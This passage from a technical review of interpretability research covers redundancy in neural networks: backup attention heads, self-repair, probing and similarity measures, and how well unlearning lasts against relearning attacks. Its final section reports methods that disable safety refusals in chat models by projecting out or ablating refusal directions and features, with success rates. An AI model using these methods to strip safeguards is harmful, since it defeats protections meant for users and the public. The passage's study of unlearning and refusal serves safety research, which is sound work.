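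Heads in the middle layers scored as mostly synergistic, and those in early and late layers as mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, a small model with published training checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start and developed during training. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell much more than when they added noise to random heads. Noise in the redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

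Functional redundancy would produce that result, but so would heads that contribute little to mathematics. The score also isn't specific to any capability. It measures how heads' activity levels relate to one another over time, so each head gets one score for everything it does. Recording only the size of an output also discards its direction, which probably carries the content. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the calculation defines redundancy as the minimum mutual information, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide separately. For the two-bit copy, this gives 1 bit, which is the answer to avoid when forecasting damage.

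Another experiment in the study is closer to relearning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on worked mathematics, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, only the most redundant half, or a random half. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the usual method in relearning attacks, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The model was improving a skill rather than recovering a lost one, so this is only weak evidence against using the ranking to predict recovery.

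A different estimator suits a particular capability better. It trains one probe on each of two sources to predict the same label, penalizes disagreement between the probes, and measures how much they can predict while agreeing. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses it to compare models before and after unlearning, but the two sources could also be two layers or heads of one untouched model. In the copy code, both probes can predict the bit. In the two-bit copy, probes that see independent bits can agree on every input only by giving a constant answer, so the measured redundancy is correctly zero. The result still depends on the type of probe and on how strictly the training enforces agreement.

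### Diffused redundancy

Most attempts to measure redundancy in neural networks have used probes without any formal decomposition. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, asked how many neurons of a layer a probe needs if it gets them at random. They worked with image models, and the procedure starts with a frozen network and a labelled task:

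1. Record the layer's activations for every image and train a linear probe on all $d$ neurons.
2. Choose $k$ neurons at random, train a new probe on those alone, and repeat for five random choices.
3. Find the smallest $k$ at which the average accuracy reaches a set share $\delta$ of the full layer's accuracy.

The score is the share of neurons that the probe could do without:

$$\text{DR} = 1 - \frac{k_{\min}}{d}$$

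In ResNet50, an image classifier whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, a probe using a random fifth of those neurons came within 5% of the accuracy it reached on CIFAR-10 with all of them. With $\delta$ at 90%, a tenth was enough, for a score of 0.90. The same layer scored only 0.20 on distinguishing 102 kinds of flower, so the probe needed about 1,600 neurons. The score depends on both the layer and the task, and a single figure for the whole network would hide most of this variation.

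How the network is trained also matters. Nanda and colleagues found higher scores after adversarial training, which makes a classifier resist small malicious changes to an image. Narrowing the last layer lowered the score, and with only eight neurons left, a probe needed nearly all of them. The strength of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made almost no difference, although dropout might be expected to spread information across neurons.

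Once a random subset held more than about 20% of the layer's neurons, a probe on it did about as well as a probe on the same number of top principal components. This suggests that so many random subsets work because the layer's useful variation fits into far fewer dimensions than it has neurons, so any large enough sample of neurons captures it. This is a form of duplication, but it is a property of the layer's geometry and doesn't imply separate mechanisms.

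The two-unit example shows another weakness: the score can count a code as redundant when the probe can't read it. If $\delta$ is 90% and at least one unit is required, the copy code scores 0.5, because one unit gives the same 100% accuracy as both. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, can't read the exclusive-or code, so its accuracy is 50% with both units. Its accuracy is also 50% with one unit, so the score is again 0.5. A probe that can learn exclusive-or has 100% accuracy with both units and 50% with one, so the score drops to zero. Nanda and colleagues' probes read the full layer well, so their main findings don't depend on this flaw. It would matter for a capability that a linear probe can barely read, and subtracting the accuracy of guessing would expose such cases.

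Guessing may be too low a baseline for a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes for sentiment on the language model BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Random networks preserve some of the structure in their input, so a probe can beat guessing even when the model has learned nothing. The relevant measure is how much better the probe does on the trained model than on the random copies. A diffused-redundancy score for a language model would need the same control.

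Measurements on language models agree with those on image models, though none follows the full procedure for a capability someone wants to remove. In Llama2-7B, *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked 352,256 feed-forward neurons by how well they indicated a language skill, then trained probes on consecutive groups of 64. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest groups beat chance. More recent work measures text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that embeddings from large language models performed almost as well when cut to about 128 dimensions, under 4% of the original number. The older E5-large lost about 13 points at 128 dimensions, an eighth of its size. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites an experiment by Takeshita and colleagues in which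 randomly deleting up to half the dimensions did little harm to retrieval and classification. These embeddings serve broad tasks such as sorting texts by topic, and a vector can be redundant for those tasks while holding a rare fact in only one place.

### Removing directions until a probe fails

A researcher can count directions instead of spare neurons. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection to remove information such as gender from a representation. The method trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing. For a concept with two values, each deletion is the projection used in directional ablation. The number of rounds looks like a count of the directions in which the representation stores the concept.

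Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on gender in GloVe, a set of word vectors. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly at first, but with only 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the stopping point depended on the type of probe. The count also depends on how well the direction is chosen in each round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, and protected gender against linear classifiers about as well, so the 35 directions can't have been independent copies.

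A more basic problem is that the count depends on the coordinates. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* with an example that uses two numbers, a concept $S$ and unrelated noise $N$. If the representation is $(S, N)$, the classifier uses the first coordinate, and deleting it leaves only noise, so the count is one. The same information can be stored as $(S+N,\ N)$, and either version can be converted into the other. In the second version, the classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to recover $S$. Deleting that direction leaves the sum of the coordinates, $S+2N$, which still carries a little information about $S$. Another classifier can use that information, so the count is two.

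The choice of geometry can change the count a lot. Jin and colleagues simulated a concept that needs two directions in a space with eight coordinates. The count was two when they only rotated the coordinates, but eight in every trial when they stretched them unevenly. Measuring angles relative to the data's covariance brought it back to two each time, though they don't regard that as the one correct geometry. A researcher who reports a count therefore has to fix the geometry, the probe, its regularisation and the stopping rule in advance.

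For the copy code, the count instead understates redundancy. Two identical units always move together, so their activations lie on the single line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The first classifier finds that line, and deleting it removes both copies, so the count is one, the lowest possible score, even though the code is perfectly redundant. Diffused redundancy is high for this code, so the two measures could rank a set of capabilities in opposite orders.

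They disagree because they simulate different kinds of damage. The copy code still works after losing a unit, but not after losing the direction that its units share. A representation is redundant only relative to a particular intervention, so a score based on deleting neurons may be of little use for predicting the effects of steering or directional ablation.

### Similarity between layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Xu and colleagues used to compare activations before and after unlearning, needs no probe and no labels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing two layers, or two networks, on the same inputs. For each layer, it measures how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, which gives a table of similarities. It then compares the two tables. With activations $X$ and $Y$,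 one row per input and each column centred on zero, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Rotating a layer's activations or scaling them all equally leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because an index that ignored every invertible linear change would give the same score to any two layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, if their activations varied enough. They also point out that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that it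 failed a test of sensitivity to principal components. A single hazardous fact probably accounts for very little of a layer's variance, so two layers could have a CKA near 1 even if only one holds the fact.

CKA can be badly inflated when there are far fewer inputs than dimensions. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated a CKA of 0.976 between two sets of unrelated random numbers, using 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, which is a realistic size for a language model. In so many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each sample resembles only itself. The two similarity tables then have large values only on their diagonals, and because the diagonals match, the score is high. A corrected estimator reduced it to 0.001.

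A high CKA score is hard to interpret even after the correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models, none derived from another, and found corrected scores from 0.61 to 0.80. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training on similar material seems to make models' representations more alike. Two components can therefore be similar without either being able to replace the other.

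The choice of similarity measure can reverse a conclusion. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared how CodeLlama-7B represents the same 164 problems in different programming languages. Python was unusually close to the other languages when measured by cosine similarity between averaged activations, but further away than the average language when measured by CKA.

Even when CKA is computed correctly, a high value between two layers of one transformer is weak evidence of redundancy. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their representations should be similar anyway. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) interprets high similarity among late layers as a sign that they refine the representation little further, but warns that it doesn't show that one layer copies another. CKA also can't distinguish two parallel pathways from two layers in sequence on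 a single pathway, where removing the earlier layer may deprive the later one of its input.

### Readable information and used information

Researchers train a probe using the correct answers, whereas the model's later layers have fixed weights and may use only some of the information the probe can find. Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each subset of neurons, so their result doesn't mean that ResNet50 itself would keep working if someone deleted the other four fifths of its last hidden layer.

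*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes two different networks on which a linear probe would succeed. One organises its representation around the concept. The other represents the input as a rich nonlinear mixture, and the concept is just one of many things a linear probe could extract from it. A probe can also fail when the concept is present, because a network that packs many features into few dimensions may store each one as a direction that a linear probe cannot recover. Probe accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how a model organises a capability, and an even less reliable guide to whether the model relies on it.

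Information that the model doesn't use may still help predict recovery, though. An attacker who fine-tunes a model trains new connections using the correct answers, much as a researcher trains a probe. If unlearning left intact a copy that the original model didn't use, the attack could connect that copy to the output. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Kaleem's results suggest that the link between probes and relearning is weak at best.

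To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on the model. In amnesic probing, which Jin and colleagues describe, a researcher deletes the directions that probes found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes, compared with deleting the same number of random directions. A single deletion isn't enough to detect redundancy, because the model's answers stay the same both when a backup replaces the deleted copy and when the model never used that copy. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to disable the suspected copies separately and then together.

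## Why can a model keep working after a component is ablated, and can its backups be found first?

Disabling suspected copies one at a time can be misleading because later parts of a transformer can compensate for the loss of an earlier one. The ablated component then looks unimportant even though the intact model relied on it. Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair. It is probably the most direct evidence of functional redundancy in language models, though some self-repair doesn't involve backups.

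### Direct and total effects

The final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so a researcher can calculate each component's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the correct next token's logit (the token's raw score before conversion to a probability). A component's total effect is how much the logit changes when the researcher ablates the component and lets every later component respond.

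McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of ablation in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights. Their 1,209 prompts tested factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP component at a time, replacing its output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that depend on it.

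The difference came from later layers. In one example, when they ablated the attention component of layer 18, the one in layer 20 added much more to the correct answer's logit, while the other attention components barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models develop backups because of dropout, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for backups to develop.

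Only part of that 70% is evidence of backups. McGrath and colleagues also found that some late MLPs lower the logit of the most likely token, and lower it less when the attention component promoting that token is ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though the model has only one pathway for raising the logit. In the Chinchilla model, reduced subtraction made up a growing share of the compensation in deeper layers, and nearly all of it at layer 23.

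Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. This happens on almost every token, even without ablation. Ablating a layer in such a model presumably also removes the next layer's correction, which would make the total effect smaller than the direct effect even if no backup existed. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, and the best-documented backups are in GPT-2, so findings about them may not carry over unchanged to newer models.

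### Partial and uneven repair

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used general text of the kind models train on instead of factual prompts. For each head they calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

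Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair when ablated, but on average it restored only part of the lost effect. The amount also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. It ranged from almost no compensation to more than the original effect, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head. An average such as 70% therefore doesn't reliably predict what will happen on a particular prompt.

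Some of the repair is a by-product of normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which makes the divisor smaller and amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no attention or MLP components after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

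where $S$ is the divisor before ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They had to cap extreme values and treat the figure as a rough indication. The result also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, replacing its output with zeros always reduced the normalisation divisor. Replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on 91% of those tokens.

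The components that compensate also change from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda ablated another head in Pythia-160M, no neuron in the last MLP ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. A list of compensating components made from one set of prompts may therefore miss those that matter on another, which is a problem when a forget set contains varied questions.

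### Eleven heads that copy a name

The clearest case of backups comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues mapped the heads responsible. Heads in earlier layers detect which name occurs twice and direct later heads away from it. Three name-mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues also found eight backup name-movers, which contribute much more when those three are ablated.

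Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this using the margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. The margin averaged 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating all three primary heads lowered it by only 0.28, although their direct contribution had been 2.52. The backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77, which favoured the wrong name, to +0.39.

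By those figures, the known backups supplied about 1.11 of the compensation, which is only about half, and the other heads supplied about 1.17. Much of the other heads' share came from pushing less against the correct name, probably for the same reason that the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model subtracted less.

Ablating both groups together reveals the dependence between them. Ablating the eleven heads one at a time lowers the margin by amounts that sum to 0.67, but ablating them all at once lowers it by 1.30, 1.9 times as much. Neither group shows such an excess alone. Ablating the primaries together lowers the margin by 0.28, compared with a total of 0.30 when they are ablated one at a time. For the backups, the figures are 0.30 and 0.37. With all eleven heads ablated, the margin is still 1.27, about half its original size, so the model must have other routes to the answer.

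Rushing and Nanda doubt that backup heads are a separate kind of component. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also begin to move names on the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the primary heads normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that earlier layers write a signal that a name is needed, and that the first capable head responds and cancels the signal. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place for the next one. They note, however, that some other heads don't seem to have replacements. If they are right, a model could acquire backups without any training pressure to survive damage, because several heads had learned the same skill.

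### A score for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, looks for heads whose importance grows when others are missing. The researcher has to supply a primary set $S$. For every other head $u$, the method measures how much ablating $u$ changes the logits when $S$ is already gone, and subtracts how much it changes them in the intact model:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

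Here $z_0$ is the intact model's logits and $z_M$ is the logits after ablating a set $M$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ takes the variance of the changes across all logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, and averages it over prompts. A head that matters equally whether or not $M$ is ablated scores zero, while a dormant backup scores high.

Their first proposition explains why the second condition is needed. A model might have a primary unit that outputs 1, a backup that outputs 1 minus the primary's output, and an idle unit that always outputs 0. In the intact model, the backup and the idle unit both output 0, ablating either changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to each one's output is the same. Once the primary is ablated, the backup outputs 1 and the idle unit still outputs 0.

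Gong and colleagues proved that a backup unit and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those measurements can always tell them apart. The proof doesn't cover scores based on comparisons between units or on their weights. In this example, the weights would show which unit was the backup.

The second proposition describes what CoAx measures. Let $\delta_M = z_0 - z_M$ be the effect of ablating a set $M$. The interaction between two units is the effect of ablating both, beyond the sum of their separate effects:

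$$I_{\{u,s\}} = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_{\{u\}} - \delta_{\{s\}}$$

A larger group has an interaction too, which is whatever its smaller subgroups leave unexplained. Gong and colleagues proved that removing $S$ changes the effect of $u$ by exactly the sum of all the interactions between $u$ and members of $S$:

$$(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - (z_0 - z_{\{u\}}) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

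With three primaries, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. CoAx measures their combined effect without calculating each one.

Two duplicate units and two jointly necessary units have interactions of opposite sign. The table uses the squared effect on a single logit in place of $\mathcal{E}$. The intact output is 1 in the first two cases. The third case is Rushing and Nanda's example, in which A adds 1 and B subtracts 0.7.

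| Case | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | CoAx score of B, given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are duplicates | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| A and B are both necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B partly cancels A | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.49 |

The first two rows are the ablation counterparts of the copy and exclusive-or codes. The third shows that a positive interaction doesn't prove there is a backup, because it can also occur when one unit cancels another's output. CoAx gives the canceling unit, B, a negative score because B has no effect once A is gone. For the name-movers, treating each group as one unit gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which could in principle come from either backup or cancellation.

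### How well the score finds backups

Gong and colleagues used CoAx to rank the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small outside the primary set. The ranking separated the eight documented backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941 (chance is 0.5). The best standard attribution score on the intact model, a gradient method called AtP\*, reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect after removing the primaries, without CoAx's subtraction, reached 0.758. Even so, only four of the top eight heads in the CoAx ranking were documented backups.

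Comparable disturbances to other heads didn't reliably expose the same heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primaries in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in output. When they used those sets instead of the primaries, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding its scaling factors fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983.

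The labels favour CoAx because Wang and colleagues characterised the backups by ablating the primaries. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. It contained five heads, three of which were on the original list. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

They also tested whether the selected heads compensate for the ablation. After ablating the primaries, they held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs so that the heads couldn't respond to the loss. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups fixed instead and 0.27 when they held random heads fixed.

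Two measurements on the intact model nevertheless found the documented backups about as well as CoAx. One correlated the size of each head's output with the primary heads' outputs and reached 0.93. The other measured how strongly each head attends to the correct name and reached 0.96, but it requires knowing how name-movers work. Backups that standard attribution scores miss can therefore be detected in an intact model, at least when a researcher knows the primary heads or their function.

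Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker because no other model has a documented list of backups. In 12 tests covering four types of head, Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with how much each head contributed to repair on new prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 tests, but it averaged only 0.12 across the four types.

The paper also studies induction heads, which help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in eight further models from six architecture families. In every model, ablating four primary heads plus ten chosen by CoAx did more damage than ablating the same four plus ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. Choosing the ten with AtP\*, which needs no trial ablation, gave an average factor of 6.9. An earlier version of the paper suggests that conditioning may add little here because induction heads are already active together, so the redundant ones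 aren't hidden.

### Knocking out the capability

If backups keep a capability going, removing it should require ablating them too. The earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-2 Small still got 97% of the IOI prompts right after losing its three primary heads. In the current version, also ablating the eight documented backups reduces accuracy to 71%, while ablating CoAx's top eight instead of those backups reduces it to 78%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so ablating the primary heads and every documented backup still leaves much of the capability in place.

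Ablating the eight heads that AtP\* ranked highest, along with the primaries, cut accuracy to 18%. It also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as the documented knockout did. An accuracy of 18% is far below chance, so the model must often have favoured the repeated name, which suggests that it could still distinguish the two names.

Gong and colleagues judge a knockout by how closely it reproduces the effects of ablating the documented backups. CoAx did better than AtP\* on this test, with a smaller average difference in margin (0.99 against 2.70), but random heads came fairly close to CoAx, at 1.24. The test is a reasonable way to check whether a method has found the right heads, but a developer trying to remove a capability would care more about how much of it remains and whether it can return. Gong and colleagues kept all the weights frozen, so their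 experiments don't include a relearning attack.

### From ablation to unlearning

A developer who scores each component separately on an undisturbed model could miss a dormant backup and wrongly conclude that a capability has only one pathway. Predicting whether a removal will last may therefore require trial ablations. These leave the weights unchanged, so the result is still a score of the original model. Scoring all 141 candidates also takes little compute, since it needs only 283 ablation runs over the prompts and no training.

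Choosing what to ablate first is harder. CoAx needs a primary set, and adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered its AUROC to 0.74. A developer would be unlikely to have such a set for hazardous knowledge in biology. Facts may also depend heavily on MLPs, but nearly all of this evidence concerns attention heads. The earlier version of the paper reported little recoverable self-repair in a number-comparison task that relies mainly on MLPs.

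Nobody appears to have shown that the components that compensate under ablation are the ones that restore knowledge after gradient-based unlearning, and there is some reason to doubt it. Self-repair happens immediately, without training, so the model keeps answering correctly when a backup takes over. Unlearning methods that penalise correct answers would then keep changing the weights, including those of the backup that now produces the answers. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution grows gradually as the primary components weaken, so training could begin to suppress the backups well before the primary components stop working. The backups that are easiest to find by ablation may therefore be the ones that unlearning is most likely to suppress.

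Knowledge that returns only after fine-tuning could instead depend on pathways that were too weak or too disconnected to compensate immediately, which a trial ablation wouldn't reveal. Or the original pathway may survive but be blocked near the output, as in Kaleem's frozen-layer models. To find out which happens, researchers would have to identify backups in the original model, unlearn the capability, and track whether those components carry it again after relearning.

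## Does a behaviour spread over several directions resist steering and projection?

Researchers have studied the directions behind refusal more than those behind any other behaviour. Results on refusal can't show directly how facts survive unlearning, because a model may know everything it refuses to explain and loses no facts when it stops refusing. They are still useful because researchers have deleted refusal's directions separately and together, and have trained models to rely on more of them.

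In most chat models, projecting out one direction is enough to suppress refusal. In one experiment in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), this cut refusals of harmful prompts from 93.8% to 6.3%. The result doesn't show that this was the only direction that would have worked.

### Concept cones

Arditi and colleagues' averaging method gives one direction for each layer and token position, even if other directions would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by gradient descent, adjusting the direction but not the model's weights. They looked for a direction that stops the model refusing harmful prompts when deleted, without changing its answers to harmless ones, and makes it refuse harmless prompts when added.

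They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are orthogonal directions and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With two basis directions, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would push away from refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, more so in small Qwen models than in large ones.

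A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five separate mechanisms, because its basis directions, though orthogonal, can still affect each other in later layers. Suppose an activation is $(3, 4)$. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the second at 4 in that layer. But if a later layer adds the first coordinate to the second, the second becomes 7 in the intact model and stays at 4 after the deletion.

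Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in practice. They trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the standard one, and deleting either of them weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\lambda}, \mu)$$

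where $\tilde{x}_{\mu}$ is the activation when $\mu$ has been deleted throughout the model. In other words, deleting one direction doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues penalised violations of this condition and found several directions that nearly met it. Deleting any one of them disabled refusal more often than deleting a random direction, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together disabled refusal more often than deleting one, and deleting four or more disabled it more often than deleting the standard direction. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

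That may be right, but it doesn't make the mechanisms redundant. If each could sustain refusal alone, deleting one would do almost nothing, but here it disabled refusal on some prompts. The results fit at least as well with the idea that different directions matter for different prompts. In that case, deleting several would also do more than deleting one.

Adding a direction is also inconclusive, because an intact model still has its other refusal mechanisms, and the added direction may produce refusal by triggering them. Showing that the direction is sufficient on its own requires disabling those mechanisms.

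### One dimension or many?

Papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how many directions refusal involves. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues that it involves many, and estimates one for each of 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a question is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

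The directions partly reflect how a model refuses. For example, steering along one produced moral objections, while steering along another produced short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that deleting components of the refusal direction also changed how the model refused. In one test, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% of answers, while softer deflections rose from 35% to 50%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds separate directions for refusing because the model lacks knowledge and because the request is unsafe.

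Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control. Control should improve as the researcher uses more dimensions, up to that number, and then level off. This should hold both when adding directions to cause refusal and when deleting them to prevent it. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one dimension worked about as well as two, three or five.

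These findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues also found that several different directions each gave good control. They counted how many directions a researcher needs to control at once, whereas the cone experiments and the 11 categories show how many different directions exist. A behaviour can have several such directions without being redundant, if controlling any one of them is enough.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* presents evidence that refusal involves many directions, but it also reports a single direction that works broadly. Directions from individual categories mostly transferred poorly. Deleting the main safety direction turned only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals on a mixed test set into non-refusals, depending on the model. Deleting a direction estimated from all 11 categories converted 69.5% to 87.1%. The paper attributes this broader effect to a shared core,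 which it found with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. A small set of features recurred across all the categories, while others were specific to a topic or style.

The same paper reports that steering along any of the directions has nearly the same effect, but this evidence is weaker. At the steering strengths it tabulates, most directions made the models refuse at least 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which left little room for the directions to differ.

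The evidence conflicts more for refusals that don't come from safety training. Wang and colleagues told models to refuse every request, and couldn't reliably control the refusals even with five dimensions. Deleting the directions barely reduced refusal in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. However, they estimated these directions from complete question-and-answer texts, but estimated the safety directions from prompts alone. So the five dimensions may have failed because they captured the wrong part of the process, not because this kind of refusal needs more than five.

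Some models don't fit the single-direction account. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that deleting the usual direction in GPT-OSS-20B reversed only 4% of refusals while leaving the text coherent. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

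*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations and written reasoning each carry refusal in one such model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights. Changing only the activations reversed 39% of refusals, changing only the written reasoning reversed 48%, and changing both reversed 94%. The two separate effects add up to 87%, close to the joint figure, so most of the result looks like two partial contributions. The paper describes the two signals as redundant, but if either could sustain refusal alone, changing only one would have reversed almost no refusals.

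### Redundant components behind one direction

A steering dimensionality of one makes redundancy between directions unlikely, but components could still be redundant. Like the two units of the copy code, many heads and MLPs could write the same signal along one direction, and deleting that direction would remove all their contributions at once.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* gives an example of many connections feeding one quantity. Ablating 3,000 connections between components, about 1% of the candidates, reduced refusals from 93.8% to 20.3%. Restoring a single coordinate of the layer 15 activations at every prompt token recovered 94.2% of the lost tendency to refuse, measured from the model's output probabilities. The paper doesn't test whether some of those connections can replace others.

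Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for replacements among sparse-autoencoder features. For each harmful prompt, they searched for a set of features that disabled refusal when ablated together. Some of these features were inactive in the intact model. When they ablated only the active features, they disabled refusal on far fewer prompts (372 instead of about 600 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma-2-2B). The inactive features must therefore have switched on once the others were ablated, much as backup attention heads do.

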